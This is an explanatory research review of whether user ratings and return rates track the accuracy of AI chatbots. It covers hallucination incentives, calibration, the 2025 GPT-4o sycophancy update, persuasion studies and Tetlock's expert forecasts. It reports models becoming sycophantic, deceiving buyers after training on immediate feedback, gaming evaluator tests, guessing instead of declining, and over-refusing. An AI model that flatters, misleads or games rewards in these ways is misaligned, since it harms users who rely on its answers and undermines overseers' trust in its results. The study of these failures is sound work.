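The researchers tested the result with 200 people recruited online. Each participant asked the assistant about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to keep the product.

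| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the time (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the time, people were about equally satisfied with the two assistants, although one served them far better. The company could not have identified the better one from satisfaction ratings. Immediate satisfaction correlated with utility for the assistant trained on hindsight feedback, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other.

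The study covered only ten shopping scenarios and used replies written in advance. Because it also left out the untrained model, the human results show only that hindsight feedback works better than immediate feedback. Only the simulations show that training on immediate feedback made the assistant worse than it was before.

Effects on other subjects were smaller. On the hallucination questions in the TrustLLM benchmark, the original Llama 3 model averaged 0.44, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.43 and the one trained on hindsight 0.50. Training to sell televisions dishonestly seems to have barely harmed the model's general accuracy, and training to sell them honestly may have improved it slightly.

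Judging advice in hindsight also requires an outcome that shows whether the advice was right. A buyer can see whether a television has the promised resolution, but the pancreatic cancer patients who read Google's advice on fat had no comparable way to check it. Simulating the outcome could help only if the simulator could accurately predict how the advice would affect the patients, and a developer with such a simulator could use it to check the advice directly.

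### Training models to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) measured whether people changed their minds, not whether they approved of the answers. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers had an AI with web search check about 467,000 of the models' factual claims. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

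Several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing each reply with a reward model for persuasion (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | No significant change | +4.9 points |

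Persuasion here is the change in people's agreement, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The reward model worked much like one in RLHF, except that it predicted changes in belief instead of preferences. At each turn a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell much more between the two versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not disclosed everything it changed, so it is unclear whether training on approval caused the drop.

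An instruction to use plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models persuaded people by making many claims, and the more they made, the larger the share they got wrong. In the most persuasive setups, the models made 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

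The same problem arose differently in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where wrong answers became more convincing. Here, people responded to detail, and errors came with the detail. Even so, four-fifths of all the claims were accurate, and the models, unlike an ordinary chatbot, had instructions to persuade people.

### When approval and accuracy rise together

RLHF has also made models more truthful. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that the model gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It also made up information roughly half as often when working from a text the user supplied. RLHF may not account for all of the improvement, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions and InstructGPT had also learned from example answers written by people.

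Raters can reward accuracy when they can recognise it. Someone with a short text in front of them will often notice if a summary mentions something that isn't in it. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues fits this explanation, since accuracy rose most when both the model and the reward model were given the passage.

RLHF may also leave accuracy unchanged. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a recent reward model and found that training changed neither its accuracy nor its stated confidence. When they added a penalty for long answers, the answers became shorter, but the model became overconfident and got more open-ended trivia questions wrong. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. When developers correct one bias in a reward model at a time, training may therefore exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues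 examined 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to rule this out.

Developers also now rely heavily on automatically checked rewards, as Wen and colleagues did in their control experiment. Such rewards work for mathematics and programming, and for questions about facts or a document if there is an answer key.

These methods don't cover advice about one patient's treatment or one person's lease, because nobody has written down the right answer in advance. They also don't cover much of what makes an answer good, such as whether it mentions the most important risk. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes RLHF as still a popular way to control how models behave, and Lamparth and colleagues note that it is mainly used for goals that can't be checked automatically.

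Even where a check exists, it usually covers only part of the answer. A model rewarded for the right final number can reach it by bad reasoning, and readers often need the explanation too. A program can also pass a few simple tests and fail most of the rest, like the one that passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's. More thorough tests would make the reward more reliable, but writing them takes much more work than collecting a thumbs-up.

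## Why do models guess when they could say they do not know?

Models guess partly because a guess usually scores better than "I don't know". Most of the benchmarks that developers use to compare models reward only right answers, so declining to answer scores the same as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this scoring is why *hallucinations*, meaning plausible but false statements, persist in finished chatbots. They also argue that models would make such errors before any grading began, just from learning to imitate text. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

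### Errors from clean text

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Some of that text is false, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model would produce errors even if all of it were true.

Their proof rests on the idea that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A language model gives every statement a probability, so anyone can turn it into a judge of validity by counting statements above some cut-off as valid and the rest as errors. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this judge on a mixture of half valid statements from the training source and half randomly chosen errors. They prove that

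model's error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

If the judge gets 10% of the mixture wrong and the other terms are small, at least 20% of what the model writes will be wrong. The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its source. Pretraining should keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very poorly.

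The judge does well on spelling and grammar, which follow patterns, and badly on birthdays, which don't. For arbitrary facts like these, the bound becomes roughly

hallucination rate ≥ share of training facts that appear exactly once

A model can memorise a fact that appears only once in its training text. But if many facts appear only once, the source probably contains many more that the text missed altogether. (Alan Turing used the same reasoning to estimate how likely the next item in a sample is to be new.) When a sentence calls for a missing fact, such as someone's birthday, a model that imitates its source will give a date about as often as the source would, but it has to make the date up.

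In the researchers' example, 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, so a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts an allowance for chance, which would lower this minimum to about 8% with a million training facts, but only to 19% with a billion.

The bound doesn't explain every hallucination. Books and articles usually get many mentions, yet models have often made up references to them. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because models read text in chunks, not letters. The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory defined fact as whatever the source documents contained.

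None of this forces a finished chatbot to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could answer questions using a list of known answers and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Later training could teach a model to do something similar.

### Why a guess scores better

If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a model with probability p of being right scores p on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing therefore raises its expected score even when it picks someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

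Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The average score for guessing is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) shows that this is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds t. For a model that is 30% sure:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Better choice |
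|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | "I don't know" |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | "I don't know" |

(The 2025 paper misprints the cost at t = 0.75 as 2.)

Exams have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. They also want to change the main benchmarks, because adding a few specialised hallucination tests would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

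*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers to real users' questions out of 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help and a 5 or 6 for a fair answer with problems such as factual errors, so a partly made-up answer can score higher than an honest "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found no reward for abstaining in four other widely used benchmarks.

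This establishes the incentive but not how strongly it affects models. A benchmark's scoring shapes a model directly only if developers also use it in training. Otherwise it influences the model through their decisions, such as which version to release. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimise for these scores throughout development. This is plausible, but they did not measure the effect.

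### Similar knowledge, very different error rates

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions with short answers.

| | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini does slightly better than GPT-5 thinking mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5 thinking mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51, both below the zero that a model would score by declining every question.

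In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison and then told both models that only right answers would earn credit. The share of questions the GPT-5 model declined fell from 63% to less than 2%, and its accuracy rose from 16% to 22%, slightly above o4-mini's 20%. The two models seem to have about the same amount of knowledge, and differ mainly in how often they guess.

The researchers also tested whether accuracy scores discourage developers from reducing errors. They had each of four leading models of the time answer every SimpleQA question twice and then check whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the final response was an abstention. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

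| | Right, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four. When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, and also with no penalty. With no penalty, the model never declined and instead picked the better of its two answers.

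### Calibration before and after later training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that its probabilities matched how often it was right. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

More recent models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. They grouped the models' probabilities into ten bands and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The averages for the six models are:

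| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 68% | 6 points |
| After later training, plain format | 72% | 19 points |
| After later training, chat format | 73% | 22 points |

Calibration error rose from 6 to 42 points in the smallest Gemma model, but only from 6 to 11 in the largest Llama. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's, by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the model's answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to get a more realistic confidence estimate.

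The study covers later training as a whole, so it can't show how much of the damage comes from human approval. Reward models that favour confident wording are one likely cause, and right-or-wrong grading may be another.

Developers can also include confidence in the reward, for example with the squared-difference rule that suits studies of human calibration. Under this rule, a model that is 30% sure of an answer would be penalised 0.21 on average for stating 30%, and 0.57 for stating 90%. This requires an answer key, unlike the method Leng and colleagues used to improve calibration on school maths problems.

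Another option is to correct the wording after the model has answered. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, estimated how likely each answer was to be right, looked up hedges that express about that much confidence, and had a language model rewrite the answer with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58%. But language models scored how confident the hedges sounded, and people may read them differently.

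Even a perfectly calibrated model does best by guessing if the grader takes nothing off for errors. A model that correctly puts its chance of being right at 30% still does better by answering than by saying it does not know.

### Would users accept a model that often declines?

The commercial argument against letting a chatbot say it does not know is that users want answers and will leave for a competitor that always gives one. They notice every refusal but may never learn that an answer was wrong, particularly in subjects such as medicine and law.

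Users who can't check answers can reward guessing even more than benchmarks do, because they sometimes approve of wrong answers. Suppose users approve of 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would then be approved 52% of the time (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40%). Training on this approval would favor "I don't know" only if users approved of it more than 52% of the time. If wrong answers became more persuasive and the approval rates rose to 85% and 65%, that threshold would rise to 71%.

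Some evidence suggests that people dislike refusals. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, refusals lowered crowdworkers' ratings much more than factual errors did. Kim and colleagues found that even first-person hedges made people less willing to use a system. Neither study followed users of a real product to see whether they left.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions, and warns that declining so often could severely limit a model's usefulness. That worry is reasonable, but it is the researchers' opinion, not a finding about users. Benchmarks like this one and SimpleQA contain much harder factual questions than most people ask, so a model that declines half of them might decline few everyday requests.

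*KGHaluBench* suggests making refusals more helpful by telling users where they could find reliable information. A chatbot could also give a less specific answer, such as the year of someone's birth without the day.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four models to give less specific answers when they were less confident. For each question about when or where a famous person was born or died, they collected 20 answers from the model and found the most specific detail that at least 16 shared. If the dates differed but at least 16 answers gave the same year, the model learned to answer with the year. If fewer than 16 answers shared any detail, it learned to say "I don't know". The method needs no answer key, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

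The researchers scored a wrong answer as −1 and "I don't know" as 0. Their formula gives 1 point for the right day and 0.54 for the right year. A model that is 30% sure of the day and 95% sure of the year would average −0.40 by giving the day and about 0.46 by giving the year.

After training, accuracy on dates rose by 9 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. Much of that gain may come from vaguer answers, which are easier to get right. The score that accounts for detail also rose for all four models, but the largest model's advantage over a simple rule that limited every answer to the same level of detail was less clear than the other models' advantage. Nobody asked users whether they liked the vaguer answers.

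### Can models tell what they know?

Better scoring would achieve little if models couldn't tell which of their answers are likely to be right. A model that is 30% confident in every answer should decline every question at a 75% confidence threshold, which would avoid errors but make the model useless.

Models have some ability to tell when they do not know an answer. When the GPT-5 model in the *Nature* comparison could decline, 43% of the answers it gave were right. When it was told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, and its overall results imply that about 9% of those extra answers were right. So it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. But it was still too willing to answer, since more than half of the answers it chose to give were wrong.

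Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, show that a model's confidence affects whether it declines to answer. They first recorded four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also changed the internal signals linked to confidence. The model abstained less when they strengthened those signals and more when they weakened them.

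This answers part of the objection, because a model that already uses its confidence to decide when to abstain could learn a stricter threshold. But that confidence can be wrong. The models' verbal confidence ratings also predicted when they abstained, but they were worse at predicting whether the answer was right.

Reasoning before answering may help a model notice what it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reports that the company's first reasoning models declined more questions than its non-reasoning models. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined almost none, so reasoning alone doesn't make a model cautious.

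*Know2Guess* (2026) tested smaller open models on questions they should answer and questions they should decline:

| | Correctly declined | Needlessly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 94% | 4% |

Qwen3-8B had a perfect score in the first column, but it also declined more than a third of the questions it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B was much better at separating questions it should answer from those it should decline, but it answered only 48% of the answerable questions correctly. It declined just 6% of them, so most of the rest were presumably wrong answers. The model detected many questions that called for abstention but missed most gaps in its own knowledge.

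The leading models in the *Nature* experiment had a similar weakness. They declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Stating the penalty helps models use information about their own reliability, but it doesn't fix errors they make with high confidence.

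### How often leading models guess now

Leading models now get most questions right on at least one hard test of factual knowledge, but some still guess at many of the rest. The test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and has 6,000 questions in six fields, including health and law. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the instructions ask models to be clear if they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

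The test's main index penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, apparently compiled before the November 2026 releases, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first on accuracy alone, at 68%.

If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as in the test's original design, Claude Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined at most 10%. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. The third-highest accuracy score was 66%, and Gemini 4 Carbon was not in the top three, so it could have got at most about 12% wrong. As with the two OpenAI models, the more accurate model also gave more wrong answers.

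The size of the penalty therefore matters when people choose between models. If graders deducted three points for each wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2 points per hundred questions on the same results, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 30. The gap might shrink if the prompt stated the larger penalty and the models declined to answer more often.

The newest models are probably more accurate still. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on an updated version of the test, but accuracy doesn't measure how often either model guesses wrongly. Some developers report scores that penalize errors. Anthropic's early 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

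AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall without searching the web. A chatbot that can search should get more of these questions right, but if the search finds nothing, grading answers only as right or wrong still favours a guess.

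## Do satisfaction and return rates in real products track accuracy?

Satisfaction and return rates probably track accuracy when users soon find out that an answer was wrong. Otherwise, both can rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as flattery. The evidence from real products is indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic researchers have described how users rated the companies' chatbots, but did not compare the ratings with an independent check of the answers' accuracy.

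### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

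OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this combined with other changes, such as fresher data and better use of memory, to weaken the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

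Before the release, most of the evidence looked good:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Ratings and preferences in an A/B test (a trial with a small number of users) | Users seemed to like the update |
| Return rate in the A/B test | Users were more likely to come back daily |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
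| A specific test for sycophancy | None |

The return rate comes from four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI's own accounts don't mention it.

The accounts also differ on what the experts noticed. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users, and had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI put good results from users ahead of the doubts of a few experts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

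ChatGPT's most vocal users started complaining as soon as the update reached everyone. It isn't clear why the A/B test missed the problem. People may find flattery more pleasant in their own private conversations than in screenshots of someone else's. An average rating can also go up while a minority of users strongly dislike the change.

The episode is limited evidence about accuracy. Users came back more often to a chatbot that was less honest about their ideas, but it may have answered factual questions just as well. The versions that reached the A/B test had scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and OpenAI gives no figures for factual errors.

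Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over problems such as hallucination and unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before a release.

OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users eventually learn how the advice turned out, as they did in the shopping experiment with hindsight feedback, but much less with medical or legal advice.

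OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please users. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that the company looks at return rates because a user's return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Returning is often a sign of usefulness, but the sycophantic version also did well on this measure.

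### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

Users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, conversations in which users left moral judgements to Claude, and conversations in which they left personal decisions to it.

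One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest. The grades for the first kind, which the researchers call *reality distortion potential*, come closest to a measure of accuracy:

| Grade | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass |
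| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms delusions or makes information up |

However, these grades mostly reflect sycophancy. In the moderate and severe cases, Claude usually validated something the user already believed and rarely invented facts. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, which is hard to check.

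The grading was also fairly rough. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader that always chose "mild" would pass it on every conversation except the severe ones.

About one in 1,300 of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 had severe reality distortion potential. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software.

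The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate and severe cases of each of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average for the set. This held across subjects, so the difference isn't just due to people rating conversations about relationships more generously than ones about code.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these users often knew something had gone wrong, while those who had adopted a false belief may not have.

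That explanation is plausible, but the result is partly due to how the researchers identified the groups. They identified the second group partly from expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are likely to rate it badly. They also treated remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as one sign that someone had adopted a false belief, and such remarks usually come from satisfied users.

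The study also can't show how the same people would have rated a more honest reply. Ratings covered whole conversations, so a thumbs-up may have been for something else Claude said. Rating was also optional, so the people who left ratings may not be typical.

Users appeared to prefer distorting replies, but choosing replies with Anthropic's reward model neither raised nor lowered the share of such replies by much. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to bring out distorting replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among them. Raw thumbs ratings may therefore be riskier to train on than a reward model with broader aims, which fits OpenAI's view that its new signal had weakened a better one.

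### Do people want to return to a chatbot that agrees with them?

People say they do, according to three experiments with 2,405 Americans in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In two of them, participants imagined themselves as a person in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where other users had judged that person to be in the wrong, and then read a reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

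The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the approving chatbot in the live experiment and in one of the imagined ones.

| | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Would use it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
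| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint that participants described the approving and disapproving chatbots as objective or fair about equally often, so participants didn't seem to notice that the approving chatbot was simply taking their side.

Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore arise more because people dislike criticism than because they like flattery.

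The live experiment also did not compare right advice with wrong advice. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as the opposite. The conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so the disapproving chatbot must sometimes have criticised people who had done nothing wrong, and users who preferred the approving one were not always mistaken. The imagined disputes had a clearer standard, but it was only the opinion of Reddit users.

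The 13% difference is in what people said they would do, on a seven-point scale, so it doesn't mean that 13% more of them would come back. OpenAI's A/B test recorded actual visits, which makes it better evidence of what users do, but the versions it compared probably differed in more than flattery. The two results agree, which makes it more likely that sycophancy itself brings some people back.

### Warmer models made more mistakes

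If a company makes its chatbot friendlier to please users, the chatbot may also become less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content, and trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies. They then compared each model's answers before and after the training.

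| Type of question | Average rise in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers found an average rise of 7.4 percentage points. The rise was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France, and about 12 when the user expressed sadness. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which must describe some of the worse combinations of model and question, since the average was below 10 on every task.

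Warmth was probably the cause, not just the extra training. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The rewriting could have affected more than tone, for example by softening corrections, although the researchers checked a sample of 50 replies. Telling a model to be warm instead of training it had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

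Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so these tests mostly didn't detect the problem. A company that relied on them could make its chatbot friendlier, see its ratings improve and not realise that the chatbot was giving worse medical answers. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't collect ratings, so they can't show that users would have preferred the less accurate versions. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, though, people were more likely to agree with a wrong answer when it was warm.

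### When users notice and leave

Ratings should be much more informative when failures are easy to see, such as when code crashes. A traveller whose AI assistant books the wrong date will find out from the confirmation or later at the airport. Users who keep seeing such failures have good reason to try a competitor. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong".

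Suppose a coding assistant and a health assistant each get 10% of requests wrong, and users complain about every error they notice and nothing else. If programmers notice nine errors in ten and patients notice one in ten, 9% of the coding answers will draw complaints, but only 1% of the health answers. Halving the errors would reduce complaints by 4.5 percentage points for the coding assistant and by half a point for the health assistant. A slightly friendlier tone could easily affect the health assistant's ratings more than that.

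Even in coding and travel, users notice only some kinds of failure. A traveller can check the date but may never learn that a cheaper flight existed, and programmers can miss hidden defects, as they did in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

Ratings may also become less informative as models improve. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may leave less feedback about basic failures as models become more capable, so a larger share of the feedback would come from other kinds of conversation. The remaining errors will tend to be ones users can't see, so ratings will depend more on tone and agreement.

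Return rates are harder to interpret than ratings. People may keep using a chatbot because their employer pays for it or because it remembers their earlier conversations. In the short run, a bad answer can even increase use, since someone whose code doesn't work may come back several times that day to get it fixed. Returning with new tasks over several months is a better sign that the earlier answers were useful.

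Companies could test this directly by having experts grade a random sample of rated answers without seeing the ratings, then comparing the grades with the ratings separately for code, health, law and other subjects. They could also give similar groups of users two versions of a chatbot that differ in accuracy but sound alike, and measure whether users of the less accurate one leave, and how soon.

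## Do markets for human experts reward confidence over accuracy?

Markets for human experts often reward confidence more than accuracy, especially when clients can't easily compare past advice with what happened. When clients see that the advice was wrong, they tend to turn against the advisers who sounded most certain.

### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing political and economic experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. For each question, they rated how likely three possible outcomes were on a scale from 0 to 10, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. One question might ask whether a government would lose ground,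 hold its position or strengthen it at the next election. (Some accounts give the total as 82,361 forecasts and others as about 28,000, probably because the first figure counts the three ratings separately.)

The experts did little or no better than well-informed non-experts, and often did worse than they would have by calling all three outcomes equally likely. They were also overconfident. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

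The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock's study underestimates experts. He argues in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Easier questions would probably have made the experts look better, but this objection doesn't explain why some did better than others on the same questions.

The experts' accuracy depended on their style of thinking. Tetlock calls experts who explain most things with one big theory *hedgehogs*, and those who draw on many ideas and accept uncertainty *foxes*. Foxes were more accurate. The two groups did not differ in political ideology, qualifications or access to classified information, according to an essay by Dan Gardner and Tetlock in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011).

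Yet hedgehogs got more attention. Begley writes in *Why pundits get things wrong* that the more the media celebrated a pundit, the less accurate the pundit was. But the relationship between fame and thinking style was fairly weak. In the book, Tetlock reports a correlation of 0.28 between balanced thinking and being less in the limelight, so each accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. He thinks causation runs both ways, because overconfident experts are more quotable and may be more eager to appear in the media.

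Tetlock's newspaper column *The problem with punditry* gives examples of overconfidence. Optimistic experts gave rosy scenarios an average probability of 65%, but only 15% came true. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios 70%, and 12% came true. Under the squared-difference rule, the optimists would lose 0.38 points per scenario, while someone who gave every scenario a one-in-three chance would lose only 0.16. Tetlock says such experts rarely faced consequences for being wrong. Nobody tracked their accuracy, so viewers could not see how much of it they gave up by choosing the more entertaining expert.

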